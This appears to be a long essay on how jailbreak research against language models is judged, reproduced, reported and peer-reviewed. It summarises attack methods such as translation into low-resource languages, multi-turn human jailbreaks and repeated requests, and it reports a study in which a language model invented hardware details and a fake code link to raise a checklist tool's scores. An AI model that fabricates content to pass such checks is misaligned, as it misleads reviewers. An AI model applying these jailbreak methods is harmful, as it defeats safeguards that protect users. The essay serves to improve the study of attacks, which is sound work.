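If the judge makes errors at the same rates on both attacks, their order stays the same, though the gap between them shrinks by a quarter in this example. But judges make different errors on different kinds of response. Suppose a rival attack truly succeeds on 25% of requests, and its failures are mostly plain refusals, which the judge miscounts as successes only 5% of the time. Its reported rate is 26.25%, which ranks it below the worse attack even though the same judge scored both.

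*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* used three judges to compare eight attacks. One attack translates the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, and translates the answer back. Its success rate was 96.0%, the highest of the eight, according to a judge that looks for refusal phrases, but 2.7%, the lowest, according to a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. When the researchers read 50 of the final responses from Vicuna, they found that in 31 the model had only translated the request back into English, neither refusing it nor helping with it.

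A third judge, a classifier trained on human preferences, scored DeepInception at 0%, while the language model scored it at 37.3%. The lower figure isn't necessarily the better one. People have to read and label the responses to determine which judge is right.

Extra tries make false positives worse. If a judge counts 15% of failures as successes and an attack that never works gets 50 independent tries, the reported success rate will be 99.97%. With a 1% error rate, it would still be 39.5%. The same study sent Llama 2 each of 50 harmful requests 100 times with no jailbreak. The phrase-matching judge reported success on every request and the language-model judge on half of them, and some of the responses were incoherent or unrelated. The language-model judge's result is a warning to developers, since a model that refuses once may comply if the user keeps asking. It also suggests that simply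 repeating the request is a baseline worth running for any attack that gets many tries.

Researchers can choose a judge that others have already checked. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six judges with human labels on two datasets. Those that rely on a general-purpose language model were all given the same one, so that differences between them would come from the scoring procedure. JADES agreed best with the human labels overall, and the judges from two older benchmarks, StrongREJECT and HarmBench, also did well.

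However, a judge that has done well elsewhere may still do badly on a new attack. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), Maple, Yucel and colleagues built a judge from several language models and tested it on 859 responses that people had labelled. It missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. They had tuned it to miss few unsafe responses, accepting more false alarms. By the formula above, a judge that flags 37.9% of safe responses should report a success rate of at least 37.9% even if every attack fails, but in the full benchmark it reported 18.65%. The error rates from the labelled sample therefore can't hold for the full run, presumably because the sample had a larger share of responses that are hard to judge. Using those rates to correct the benchmark's results would give a negative success rate.

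The human labels need checking too. Nine people labelled the first 40 MLCommons responses and agreed well on whether each was unsafe, but one person labelled the rest. The labelled set also had no examples of two attacks that were added to the benchmark later. Researchers can avoid this gap by labelling a random sample of responses from each attack they compare.

### Whether the baseline works

A baseline with a fair budget and a good judge can still lose because it was run badly. Models read text in chunks called tokens, and some attacks search directly for a harmful sequence of tokens. The search can settle on a sequence that no typed text would produce. Older tools checked only the attack string itself, so they missed tokens that merge where the string meets the surrounding text. In 3,000 runs of one gradient-based attack, the stricter check in *AdversariaLLM* caught impossible sequences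 that earlier tools had let through in 94% of the runs, although these sequences made up only about 2% of all candidates. Fixing this and related mistakes raised the attack's measured success on Llama 2 by up to 28%, with the same model, requests and algorithm. Researchers who compared a new attack against the faulty version would have had an unfair advantage without knowing it.

The largest check of published jailbreaks, *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), is more reassuring. Fang, Zheng and colleagues had AI agents read jailbreak papers, write working versions of 30 attacks and run each under conditions as close as possible to the original paper's. The new success rates averaged 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. Individual results ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 above, and the typical gap was 5.7 points. However, the team gave an attack a second round of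 repairs only if it had fallen more than 10 points short. Going by their figures for the six repaired attacks, this raised the overall average by about 1.7 points, so without it the new rates would have averaged slightly below the published ones.

Most published rates therefore seem roughly right for the conditions in which they were measured. But Fang and colleagues used each paper's own definition of success and, where practical, its own judge. If the original judge counted useless answers as successes, the reproduction will have too.

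The agents did much better with access to the original code. Across five attacks, their average success was 86.3% when they could consult it and 66.5% when they worked from the paper's text alone, compared with a published average of 77.0%. For one complicated attack, the code added 48.6 points. Fang and colleagues picked these five partly because they had shown large gains, so the usual difference is probably smaller. Still, authors who rebuild a baseline from its paper can easily end up with a weaker attack than the original. They should say which code they used and first show that it gets close to the published result in the original conditions.

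Maple and colleagues failed to reproduce some published success rates, even though they used the settings that had worked best for each attack in preliminary tests. They give several likely reasons. Some papers count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, while others require the answer to fulfil the harmful request. Newer models may resist attacks that worked on old ones, and some attacks transfer badly. These reasons don't imply that the original authors made a mistake, but they make copying a baseline's published rate into a new table a poor substitute for running the baseline.

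The easiest useful baseline is no attack at all. Without it, failures that would have happened anyway may be credited to the attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, the stricter judge counted Vicuna's answers to 24% of plain requests as harmful. Two well-known attacks each raised that rate by only 10 points, to 34%. In the MLCommons benchmark, three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. The attack may have obscured the request, triggered refusals or produced answers that the judge couldn't interpret.

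### What reviewed papers leave out

*Chasing Shadows* gives some idea of how often such problems survive peer review, though it doesn't cover machine learning conferences. Evertz and colleagues examined 72 papers on language models and security that appeared in 2023 and 2024 at four leading security and four leading software engineering conferences. Only about half of the papers concern the security or safety of language models themselves, and the rest use the models for tasks such as finding bugs. Two researchers separately checked each paper for nine pitfalls, then resolved their disagreements.

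Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the authors had discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that Evertz and colleagues found or thought likely. The most common was an unclear model version, which fully affected 73.6% of the papers and partly affected another 12.5%. None of their authors mentioned it as a problem. In 47.2% of the papers, the authors fully, partly or probably extended their findings to models they hadn't tested. They more often discussed unchecked labels from language models, the pitfall closest to judge error, doing so in 60% of cases.

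A paper needs only one of the nine pitfalls to be counted, and some are nearly unavoidable. For example, nobody outside the company can establish whether a commercial model was trained on a public test set. Unclear model versions are harder to excuse, since authors can fix them by adding a date or version number. Reviewers at these conferences either didn't notice the problem or didn't insist on a fix. Like the count by Apruzzese and colleagues, the study covers only published papers, and applying its percentages to NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR would be hard to justify.

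Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, sort the usual review criteria by how much evidence is available when a committee decides. They argue that reviewers can check fairly reliably from the manuscript whether reporting is complete, but can only partly check whether experiments are sound and reproducible, because that depends on expertise, time and sometimes code that is released later or not at all. The classification is their own and covers computer science generally, but it fits attack papers well. For example, any reviewer can see that a table omits the number of tries, but very few will discover that the baseline's code builds impossible token sequences.

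### When a new attack appears just before the deadline

New jailbreaks appear so often that a list of baselines can be out of date by the time reviewers read it. Under NeurIPS's 2026 rules, papers that appeared online after 1 March 2026 generally count as contemporaneous work, and the committee won't reject a submission because of how it compares with them. Authors must still cite and discuss these papers and run comparisons "to the degree feasible". Any paper that influenced the submission counts as prior work, whatever its date. The conference treats preprints and published papers alike, and area chairs decide doubtful cases.

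If a stronger jailbreak went online in April, a reviewer can ask for a comparison but shouldn't recommend rejecting the paper because its attack performs worse. This protection doesn't apply to a jailbreak posted in February, even if it was only a preprint. The rule covers papers and doesn't mention new models. If a company releases a more resistant chatbot in April, the area chair has to decide whether it's reasonable to expect results on it.

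Fang and colleagues' agents took 28 minutes on average to turn a paper into a working attack, so authors will find it harder to argue that they had no time to implement a rival attack as a baseline. Running that attack on expensive models and checking that the implementation matches the original paper still take time and money.

NeurIPS also discourages committees from treating the highest score as the goal. It reminds area chairs that new approaches can't be expected to match the best existing results at first, and that not every paper needs extensive experiments. Reviewers may count insights from evaluating existing methods as original, so a careful comparison of old jailbreaks under equal budgets could qualify even if it introduced no new attack.

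### Which requests are worth making

The value of a comparison depends on the claim it is used to support, as a study of human jailbreaks shows. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, a NeurIPS 2024 workshop paper, Li et al. (2024) had people attack defended models over several turns. These attackers succeeded on more than 70% of the requests in a standard test set, while automated attacks that send a single message had reported success rates below 10% against the same defences. The comparison is unequal in at least two ways, since the human attacks differed from the automated ones in both who carried them out and how many messages they used. Li et al. advise caution in comparing the human and automated rates.

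This inequality hardly matters for the claim in the title. A defence fails if a realistic attacker can get past it, and the human attackers did. A reviewer could still ask how much time they had and whether the responses were really harmful, but a dozen more automated baselines would not show that the defences work. The inequality would matter if the paper claimed that conversations are a stronger form of attack than single messages, because testing that claim would require the same attackers, with the same time, working under both conditions.

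Later work suggests that the distinction is real. *M2S* condensed each of the human conversations into a single message, and the condensed versions did up to 17.5 percentage points better than the originals. The long conversations may therefore have succeeded largely because of what people thought to ask, with the number of turns mattering less. This is not a clean test either, because the collection consists of jailbreaks that had already worked for somebody.

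Whether it is reasonable for a reviewer to request a second model also depends on the claim. When Fang and colleagues ran their 30 attacks on ten models with a single judge, one attack's success rate ranged from 0% on one model to 100% on another. The ranking of broad approaches also changed between models. On GPT-4, attacks that learn from the model's replies averaged 71.5%, and attacks that sample many prompts averaged 45.0%. On the newer GPT-5.1, the first group averaged 26.8% and the second 50.9%. Authors who claim their attack is better in general therefore need to test several models, preferably from different developers, but one product is enough if they claim only that it has a flaw.

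Before requesting an experiment, reviewers can ask which sentence of the paper would have to change if the result went against the authors. Running the strongest baseline for 50 tries could have reversed the ranking in the example with 5% and 8%. Adding five more old attacks with one try each would have made the table longer and more impressive, but the new rows would have been as misleading as the first. Adding a third set of harmful requests has the same weakness if the same faulty judge scores them. Such additions tempt both reviewers and authors because they are easy to request and supply, and supplying them takes less work as agents take over the programming.

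Checking the judge is often a better use of time. If the authors hand-label 100 responses in which the attack failed and find that the judge counted 15 as successes, they know its false-positive rate to within about 7 percentage points. That estimate is rough, but it is enough to show whether a reported 30% success rate could really be 20%. People can read 100 responses well within the twelve-day NeurIPS response period.

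## Stating claims and limitations, and filling in the checklist

Authors who have run a fair comparison can still overstate the result. They may present a jailbreak that worked on one or two models as a weakness of language models in general. They may present a success rate on a public list of harmful requests as evidence about the chatbots people use, even though the attack never had to get past those chatbots' filters. They may also treat a response that a judge scored as harmful as actual harm, although nobody has checked whether the answer was correct or whether anyone could act on it.

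Attack authors have one advantage over most researchers. If a company says its model will never reveal a certain kind of information, a single working attack proves the company wrong. Showing that a defence works is much harder, because its authors have to consider attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Attack authors lose their advantage when they claim that models usually fail, rather than that one model can fail, because the broader claim depends on which models and requests they chose.

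### Repairing an overclaim

Suppose an abstract contains this invented sentence: "Our attack breaks the safety training of modern language models 86% of the time, putting dangerous knowledge within anyone's reach."

| Wording | What the authors did | What would support the wording |
|---|---|---|
| "modern language models" | Tested two small open-weight models | Tests on recent models of different sizes from several developers |
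| "86% of the time" | Averaged 92% and 80%, allowing 20 tries at each of 100 requests | A success rate for single tries |
| "dangerous knowledge" | Had a language model score the responses | Experts who check that the answers are correct and hard to find elsewhere |
| "within anyone's reach" | Used the models' weights and hours of computing | A test by ordinary users on a public service with its filters on |

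The authors also read 50 randomly chosen responses that the judge had scored as harmful, and found that 35 gave the requested help. If the judge missed no real successes, the attack worked on about 60% of requests (0.86 × 0.70). Because they read only 50 responses, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 49% to 71%.

A version that fits the data would be: "We tested our attack on two open-weight models with no filters, with up to 20 tries per request. A language-model judge scored at least one response as harmful for 92 of 100 requests on the first model and 80 of 100 on the second. We read 50 of the responses scored as harmful, and 35 gave the help requested. We did not test commercial services or check whether the answers were accurate."

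This version is duller and nearly three times as long, but a company can tell from it that nobody has tried the attack on a service like its own, and other researchers can see which experiment to run next.

### Why authors say too much and admit too little

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) criticised four habits: presenting speculation as explanation, failing to identify which part of a method produced an improvement, using mathematics to impress, and choosing words with misleading associations. Lipton and Steinhardt included their own papers among the examples. Steinhardt had written, without running an experiment to measure it, that having many irrelevant features in the data gives an attacker more room. The two later explained that they had been reluctant to label a core part of an argument as speculative.

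One word they objected to was "generalization", which can mean that a system works on new examples from the same dataset or that it works in the outside world. People who confuse the two overestimate what the system can do. It is easy to make the same mistake with a jailbreak that "generalises" to 50 more requests from the list it was developed on.

Lipton and Steinhardt thought reviewers were partly to blame. Early in Lipton's PhD, an experienced colleague told him that a paper needed more equations, as a comment on how reviewing works. They also suggested that reviewers let flawed papers with strong results through because a rejected paper may go to another conference, where nobody spots the flaws. They acknowledged that this was speculation, and they picked their examples by hand, so we can't infer from the essay how common any of these habits were. The more recent count in *Chasing Shadows*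 is firmer evidence of overclaiming, as nearly half of the papers seemed to extend their findings to untested models.

The most direct evidence of why researchers make such choices is what they say about themselves. Smith, Amershi and colleagues (2022), in *REAL ML*, interviewed 26 researchers and surveyed another four while developing exercises to help authors describe the limitations of their work. Over half of the 30 raised the fear that admitting limitations would make rejection more likely. One interviewee believed that reviewers reject papers for mentioning too few or too many limitations, and so disclosed only a few even when aware of others. Another kept to three or four per paper. A third said that authors want to overstate how widely their results apply because the field values general results more.

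Only one interviewee listed adversarial attacks as an area of expertise. This researcher admitted leaving out limitations that could harm society because other machine learning papers didn't mention such things.

The researchers interviewed were afraid to be candid about limitations, but nobody compared the acceptance rates of candid and less candid papers, so the interviews don't show whether that fear was justified. Smith and colleagues recruited largely through Twitter and their own contacts, and they acknowledge that the participants may have been more open to discussing limitations than most of their peers. If so, withholding limitations could be more common in the field as a whole. Some omissions also have causes other than fear. Participants complained about page limits, and two experienced researchers who said they had no trouble recognising limitations could describe them only in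 narrow terms, such as a lack of robustness.

NeurIPS tells reviewers that authors "should be rewarded rather than punished" for being open about limitations and possible harm to society. Its checklist guidelines (NeurIPS, 2026) also address authors' fear that this openness will count against them, warning that it might be worse if reviewers discovered a limitation the paper hadn't acknowledged.

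Whether it really is worse depends on how often reviewers make such discoveries. Suppose that admitting a weakness lowers a paper's chance of acceptance by *d*. If the authors keep quiet, reviewers notice the weakness with probability *q*, and noticing it lowers the chance of acceptance by *h*. Authors who care only about getting in will then keep quiet whenever

*d* > *qh*.

If reviewers notice one in four hidden weaknesses, they would have to penalize each one they notice more than four times as hard as an admitted one before disclosure improved a paper's chances. Any reviewer can see that a paper tested only one model, so its authors lose little by saying so. Reviewers have a much harder time telling from a PDF that the judge counted useless answers as successes, so authors who know about that problem have more reason not to disclose it.

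The instruction to reward openness is an attempt to lower *d*, but reviewers can lower it only so far. The NeurIPS scoring guide gives "limited evaluation" as an example of a reason to reject a borderline paper, so an author who admits to a limited evaluation gives reviewers that reason, even if they appreciate the honesty.

Authors also need to explain how a limitation affects their findings. Smith and colleagues borrow a distinction between authors who apologize for a weakness, authors who mention it only to dismiss it, and authors who consider what it does to their findings. An author who writes "We tested only two models but expect similar results on others" is dismissing the limitation. It would be more helpful to say that both models came from one developer and had similar safety training, so the attack may depend on a flaw in that training.

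### What NeurIPS asks authors to declare

NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019. In 2020 it began to require a broader impact statement, a separate section on the work's possible effects on society. The 2021 program chairs combined the two ideas into a single paper checklist. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors had wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how to discuss it.

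From then on, authors could discuss possible harm wherever it fitted best. The discussion now counted towards the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine, so a longer discussion left less room for experiments. The chairs put the checklist in the paper template, hoping that authors would think about the questions early. In that first year, authors didn't have to justify their answers or publish the checklist. NeurIPS now asks for a sentence or two after every answer, including "not applicable", and publishes the final checklist with the paper.

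The 2026 form has 16 questions. These are the ones that bear most on attacks:

| Item | What NeurIPS asks | What this means for an attack paper |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | Do the abstract and introduction reflect the paper's contributions and scope? | The models and attacker described there should be the ones tested |
| Limitations | Does the paper discuss them? | Likely candidates are few models, few runs, an unchecked judge and strong assumptions about access |
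| Statistical significance | Are there suitable error bars or something similar? | Authors should explain whether these reflect different requests, repeated responses or repeated searches |
| Data and code | Can others get them and reproduce the main results? | Scripts should cover the baselines as well as the new attack |
| Computing | Does the paper give the resources needed for each experiment? | Authors should disclose whether the whole project, including any failed or preliminary attacks, took more computing than the reported experiments |
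| Broader impacts | Does the paper discuss good and bad effects on society? | "Not applicable" is hard to defend |
| Safeguards | Does the paper describe safeguards for releasing high-risk data or models? | A collection of working jailbreak prompts would count as data |
| Use of language models | Does the paper describe any that are important to the method? | This covers a model that writes the attacks, and arguably one that judges them |

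None of the 16 checklist questions mentions a threat model, the number of tries or human checks of a judge. A careful author would discuss these under claims, limitations or experimental details, but nothing in the checklist would prompt an author who hadn't thought of them.

The checklist's guidelines are sometimes more specific than its questions. On claims, NeurIPS asks authors to reflect how far their results should generalise to other settings. Authors may mention a larger goal as motivation if they make clear that they haven't reached it. A paper can therefore open with the safety of commercial chatbots and then test two small models, as long as it is clear that the safety of those chatbots is motivation and not a finding.

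In the checklist item on statistical significance, NeurIPS warns against symmetric error bars that include impossible values, a mistake that is easy to make with highly successful attacks. If an attack works on 49 of 50 requests, the usual formula gives 98% plus or minus 3.9 points, so the interval extends to nearly 102%. Authors should use a method designed for proportions near 0% or 100%.

The NeurIPS safeguards question asks about "data or models" with a high risk of misuse and gives language models, image generators and scraped datasets as examples. Authors who release a program that generates jailbreaks, but no prompts or model, could argue that the question doesn't apply to them. They would still have to consider misuse under broader impacts, where NeurIPS suggests "providing defenses in addition to attacks" as one way to reduce harm.

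NeurIPS tells authors that answering "no" to a checklist question is perfectly acceptable with a proper justification, such as that error bars would have taken too much computing, and is generally not grounds for rejection. Reviewers can't reject a paper merely because it lacks code, unless code is central to the contribution. But the conference warns that reviewers will view "no" unfavorably on two questions, which ask whether the claims match the paper and whether the paper contains the information needed to reproduce its main results.

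NeurIPS desk-rejects papers that omit the checklist, meaning it turns them down without review. It has no such penalty for a careless or mistaken answer, which reviewers would have to notice themselves. They may not check closely, since the support for a "yes" can be in an appendix, which they need not read.

### Whether checklists change papers

The largest study of an earlier reproducibility checklist suggests that authors reported more after it was introduced. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 checklists from submissions to four language-processing conferences in 2020 and 2021. For a baseline, they used other researchers' review of what was reported in 50 papers from 2018, before the checklist existed. Reporting appeared higher on eight of the ten items they could compare. It then changed very little from one conference to the next.

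This comparison is limited because the later figures are authors' own claims, while the earlier ones were verified. Magnusson and colleagues cite results from NeurIPS 2019, where 38.8% of submissions claimed to provide code but reviewers confirmed it for only 27.7%. If language-processing researchers overstated code availability by the same margin, an apparent rise of 11 percentage points could reflect no real increase.

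Papers with more "yes" answers also tended to have higher acceptance rates, but those with "yes" for every item did worse than this trend would predict. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors had ticked every box without checking, and that reviewers judged the papers and not the forms. The general link between "yes" answers and acceptance therefore probably reflects careful authors more than any benefit of the checklist. Among reviewers at two of the conferences, 17.0% called the checklist very useful, 59.9% somewhat useful and 23.2% not useful.

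Magnusson and colleagues recommended publishing the completed forms to make authors more accountable. EMNLP, a leading language-processing conference, did so for its accepted papers in 2025. By then it was using a broader checklist that also covers ethics and risks. ACL Rolling Review, the conference's reviewing service, had based that checklist largely on the 2021 NeurIPS form. For *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) collected all 3,214 checklists from the main conference and its companion publication.

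Some authors filled in their checklists carelessly even though the checklists would be published. In 281 of the 1,809 main-conference papers (15.5%), the authors contradicted themselves, for example by answering that they had used or created no code, data or models and then that they had documented them. (The study's abstract gives 6% for all checklists and doesn't explain the difference.) When authors answered "no" to a question that called for an explanation, they wrote ten words or fewer, or nothing, 44.9% of the time. This is a crude test of care, since ten words can be enough, but 213 of the 2,074 explanations were blank. We can't tell whether authors would have been more careless if the checklists had been private, because we have no private checklists from the same conference to compare with.

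Jinnath and Zhao also report that 53% of authors did not say they had discussed the potential risks of their work. They treat this as a failure of responsibility, which seems too harsh for the field as a whole. Only 223 of the "no" answers they examined concerned risks, so most of these authors presumably marked the question as not applicable. That answer may be reasonable for a paper on parsing grammar. It would be a poor one for a jailbreak paper, but they don't report attack papers separately.

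A "yes" can also be unsupported. Authors have to point to the section that supports it, but Jinnath and Zhao found that some answered the question on risks by citing a limitations section that covered only technical details. Jinnath and Zhao didn't have time to measure how often this happened.

### Better answers or better experiments

The closest NeurIPS came to observing how authors respond to a checklist was a trial before its 2024 deadline. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that gave GPT-4 a paper and the authors' answer to each of the 15 questions then on the checklist. The model commented on each answer and indicated whether it needed improvement. Authors took part voluntarily, and reviewers never saw the results.

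The tool received 234 submissions, including repeats. Every submission got at least eight requests for improvement, and more than half got 12 or more. Of the 63 authors who completed surveys before and after using it, about 70% found it useful, and the same share planned to make changes. Among the 52 survey responses that described problems, 20 mentioned inaccurate feedback and 14 mentioned excessive strictness.

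Fourteen authors said they planned to improve their checklist justifications, and six said they would add details about experiments, datasets or computing. No more than two mentioned improving the discussion of limitations, and no more than two mentioned standard errors.

Goldberg and colleagues also compared 40 pairs of submissions in which authors had used the tool twice on the same paper. In 39 of the pairs, the authors had rewritten at least one justification, and over half of the rewritten justifications had more than doubled in length. In 22, they had changed at least one answer, including three who changed "no" to "yes" on error bars. Those three may have calculated new error bars or found that they already had some, but the analysis covered only the checklists, so we don't know which. The study also had no control group, so we don't know what the authors would have changed without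 the tool.

The researchers then tested how easily someone could cheat by having a second language model rewrite the justifications over three rounds of the tool's feedback, leaving the papers unchanged. Average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. The second model invented a hardware description for one paper and a placeholder web address for nonexistent code, and the tool gave both its top score. Current models would probably catch more false statements, but they would also write more convincing ones. A conference that let such a tool enforce its checklist would be rewarding authors for their justifications, regardless of what was in the paper.

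Authors can respond to the same checklist question in very different ways. If the question is about error bars, an attack author can tick "yes" because one minor table has them, or tick "no" and explain that more runs would cost too much. They can also spend an afternoon calculating confidence intervals from existing results, or rerun the attack from new random starting points, which may show that its lead over the baseline was luck. The three published studies of checklists mostly measure the first two responses, and none compared a paper's experiments before and after its authors saw the questions.

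Timing probably explains part of the emphasis on wording. NeurIPS announced the 2024 tool eight days before abstracts were due, when few authors could have started a large new experiment. Several of the researchers Smith and colleagues interviewed said that thinking through the limitations earlier would have led them to make different decisions or change the direction of the research. The 2021 chairs were right to put the questions into the template, but authors tend to open it when they start writing, after most of the experiments are done.

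The form of the question may also matter. NeurIPS could ask attack authors how many of the judge's verdicts they had checked by hand and how many of those were wrong. Someone who hadn't checked any would have to write "zero" or read some responses. They could also make up the numbers, but that would be fraud, which most people who tick a box too quickly would not commit.

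## Answering reviewers and what rebuttals change

Reviewers' questions arrive after the paper is written, but unlike a checklist, they are about that particular paper. Authors who want it accepted have about two weeks to answer. What they can usefully do in that time depends on the conference. ICLR lets them change the paper, while NeurIPS and ICML accept only written replies.

| | NeurIPS 2026 | ICML 2026 | ICLR 2027 |
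|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews out, discussion closed | 22 July to 3 August | 24 March to 7 April | 29 October to 11 November |
| Length of replies | 10,000 characters per review, plus further comments | 5,000 characters, then one follow-up of the same length | Any number of comments, each with a word limit |
| Revised paper | No | No | Yes, with one extra page |
| Who can follow the discussion live | Authors, reviewers and chairs | Authors, reviewers and chairs | Anyone |

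NeurIPS doesn't allow revisions, so that authors don't have to rewrite a paper in a rush. Authors can't attach files either, so they have to present a new graph as a few rows of numbers, and they may link to code only if a reviewer has asked for it. ICML has a tighter limit of 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words, and advises authors that they needn't answer every minor point. When the discussion ends, ICML requires each reviewer to justify the final recommendation and say whether the rebuttal dealt with their main concerns.

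ICLR authors may change almost anything, including the title, and can upload as many versions as they like. But reviewers and area chairs may ignore changes that depart too far from the original, which could include replacing one threat model with another.

### Another model, another baseline or a narrower claim

The reviewers of a jailbreak paper might ask for a test on a second model, a stronger baseline, and an abstract that no longer mentions "deployed chatbots", because the authors tested only open-weight models.

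Testing the attack on a second model is often the easiest reviewer request to meet. If the attack needs only queries and the code works, 100 requests with 20 tries each come to 2,000 queries, which may take an afternoon or less. Adding the baseline takes longer because the authors must first show that their copy of it works. Both sets of results fit in a comment, so the authors can provide either under any of the three sets of rules.

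Narrowing the abstract takes ten minutes, but at NeurIPS and ICML authors can only promise to do it during review. If the paper is accepted, ICML lets them make the changes reviewers suggest but doesn't require it. ICLR's rules are better suited to fixing an overclaim, because authors can rewrite the abstract during the discussion and reviewers can read the new wording before they decide on a score. Text-only replies probably push authors towards extra experiments, which look like progress, because promising to claim less looks like a concession.

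Results produced during a rebuttal also need more suspicion than those in the original paper, because the authors know what answer they want and the reviewers can't see what else they tried. For example, an attack that is no better than its baseline has an even chance of beating it on any new model. If the authors try three models and report only the best result, the attack will appear to beat the baseline seven times out of eight (1 − 0.5³ = 0.875).

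Reviewers can prevent much of this by naming the model themselves. ICML already asks them to number their questions and explain how possible answers would change their evaluation. A reviewer who writes "run both attacks on this model with 20 tries each, and I will lower my score if the baseline wins" leaves the authors little choice over the model or the number of tries.

### What happened to scores at ICLR

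Kargaran and colleagues compared review scores before and after the discussion at ICLR 2024 and 2025. Their data cover 19,077 papers and 74,776 reviews, with both scores available for about 98% of the reviews.

Most reviewers kept their scores after the rebuttal. In 2025, 75% of scores stayed the same, 23% rose and 1% fell, and the average paper's score rose from 4.78 to 5.15. In 2024, 17% of scores rose, and the average went from 4.86 to 5.14. Reviewers could give only 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10, and the most common change was from 5 to 6, the two borderline scores.

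About half of the 2025 papers ended with a higher average score than they started with, and the committee accepted 56% of those, compared with only 8% of the papers whose average stayed the same. This difference doesn't measure the effect of a good rebuttal, because the papers whose average stayed the same had started almost a full point lower. Authors also never replied to about a third of the reviews whose scores didn't change, presumably in many cases because they had given up on a paper with little chance.

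Because scores rose across the conference and the number of places didn't grow to match, a small gain can still leave a paper worse off. If one of four reviewers raises their score from 5 to 6, the paper's average rises by 0.25, less than the 0.37 the average paper gained in 2025.

To see how much the changes could matter for acceptance, Kargaran and colleagues ranked the papers by average score before and after the discussion. Nearly a fifth of the papers that started in the top 30%, about the share ICLR accepts, had dropped out of it by the end. More than 40% of those that started in the top 5% had dropped out of the top 5%. Replies to reviewers may therefore decide whether many papers near the cutoff are accepted. But rank only approximates acceptance, since area chairs don't simply take the highest averages, and many papers at the top would have been accepted anyway.

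### Other reviewers and better evidence

The two best predictors of whether a reviewer would change a score were the reviewer's own first score and the average of the other reviewers' scores, both of which were set before the authors wrote their rebuttal. Reviewers who gave low first scores tended to raise them, and more so when the other reviewers liked the paper. Disagreement between reviewers of the same paper fell by 9% to 10% overall and by 41% to 48% for papers chosen for talks. The larger drop is partly a selection effect, because a paper is more likely to be chosen for a talk if its reviewers end up agreeing that it is excellent.

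Reviewers may converge for innocent reasons. One may learn from another's review that the appendix answers their complaint, and area chairs often encourage consensus. Reviewers may also defer to the majority. Kargaran and colleagues found that many score changes, mostly increases, came within an hour of the reviews' release, when few authors could have posted a serious reply. They had no comparison group of reviewers who couldn't see the other reviews, so they can't separate these explanations.

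Convergence in reviewers' scores for an attack paper is welcome only if the majority is right. One reviewer may have noticed that the judge counts useless answers as successes, while three others were impressed by a 90% success rate. The NeurIPS consistency experiment showed that one committee can miss a serious flaw that another finds, and reviewers on the same committee can differ in the same way. If the dissenting reviewer raises their score towards the others', the scores look more reliable and the paper is published with the error. An area chair would do better to ask the other three whether they had checked the judge.

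Kargaran and colleagues also had a language model label the tactics authors used in their rebuttals for a sample of 4,000 papers. Replies that backed a clarification with evidence were associated with higher scores, and vague or evasive replies with unchanged scores. These associations were much weaker than the one with the reviewer's first score, and they varied considerably between repeated runs of the analysis. Agreeing or disagreeing with the reviewer without elaboration was also associated with higher scores, perhaps because authors do that when the complaint is small.

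A team that hand-checked its judge before submitting can answer a reviewer's question about it with evidence the same day, while a team that never read the responses may only be able to answer in generalities. The first team may get a higher score because it did better research, which the reviewer learns about from the reply. Answering with evidence is still good advice, but we can't tell from the study how much an author would gain by following it.

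### Whether the papers got better

Higher scores don't show that the papers improved, and Kargaran and colleagues describe their results as correlations, not causes. ICLR reviewers rate a paper's soundness separately from its overall merit. Of the 10,728 reviews in their 2025 data whose overall score rose, only 12% also changed the soundness score, and 72% changed only the overall score. If rebuttals mainly repaired faulty experiments, soundness scores would probably change more often. But busy reviewers may not update every score, and an author can clear up a misunderstanding about a paper that was already sound.

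A paper can also improve without its scores changing. Authors may add a fair baseline that makes their attack look less impressive, and the reviewer may see no reason to raise the score. Finding such cases would require comparing versions of the papers, not just their scores.

These figures cover every subject at ICLR. Kargaran and colleagues group their main results by year and outcome and don't separate out security or safety papers, so it isn't known whether attack authors gain more or less from a rebuttal than other authors. They may gain more, because testing another model takes little work and directly answers a common complaint, or less, if reviewers' real objection is that the field already has too many jailbreaks. The score changes are public, so anyone could check by picking the attack papers out of the 19,077.

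The analysis used a language model to identify weaknesses raised in reviews, including ethics and broader impact, but these two were not among the features most closely tied to a reviewer's first score. Novelty mattered most, followed by experiments, where reviewers often complained of weak or missing baselines. Most machine learning papers raise few ethical problems, so the pattern could be quite different for attack papers.

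### Reviewing in public

Publishing reviews might make reviewers more careful, because everyone can see a lazy review, or more cautious, because everyone can see a harsh or mistaken one. ICLR names authors and outside commenters, arguing that people who ask others to spend time on their work should be willing to be publicly associated with it. But it keeps reviewers anonymous, even though their scores count for far more, so they have less reason to worry about writing a poor review.

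That anonymity failed during the 2026 review. According to ICLR's account, the OpenReview leak covered more than 10,000 papers, 45% of the conference. One person posted comments naming the reviewers of 600 papers. Outsiders harassed reviewers and offered them bribes. ICLR froze the discussion, gave every paper a new area chair, and restored the reviews and scores from before the discussion. The new chairs could still read the authors' replies, but the reset also erased score changes by reviewers who had honestly changed their minds.

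A reviewer who remembers the leak of names may hesitate to write that a well-known lab's defence is worthless, or that a rival's attack works only because the judge is broken. If so, public reviews would make criticism milder but no more accurate. Nobody has shown that this happened, though, and the danger came more from the leak than from publishing reviews.

Making reviews public doesn't guarantee that reviewers take care. Reviewers took part in the discussion of only 40% of reviews at ICLR 2024 and 51% at ICLR 2025, even though anyone could see which reviewers hadn't replied. They might have taken part even less in private, but ICLR publishes everything, so it has no private reviews to compare with. A comparison with NeurIPS would mix the effect of openness with the effects of different forms, rules and people.

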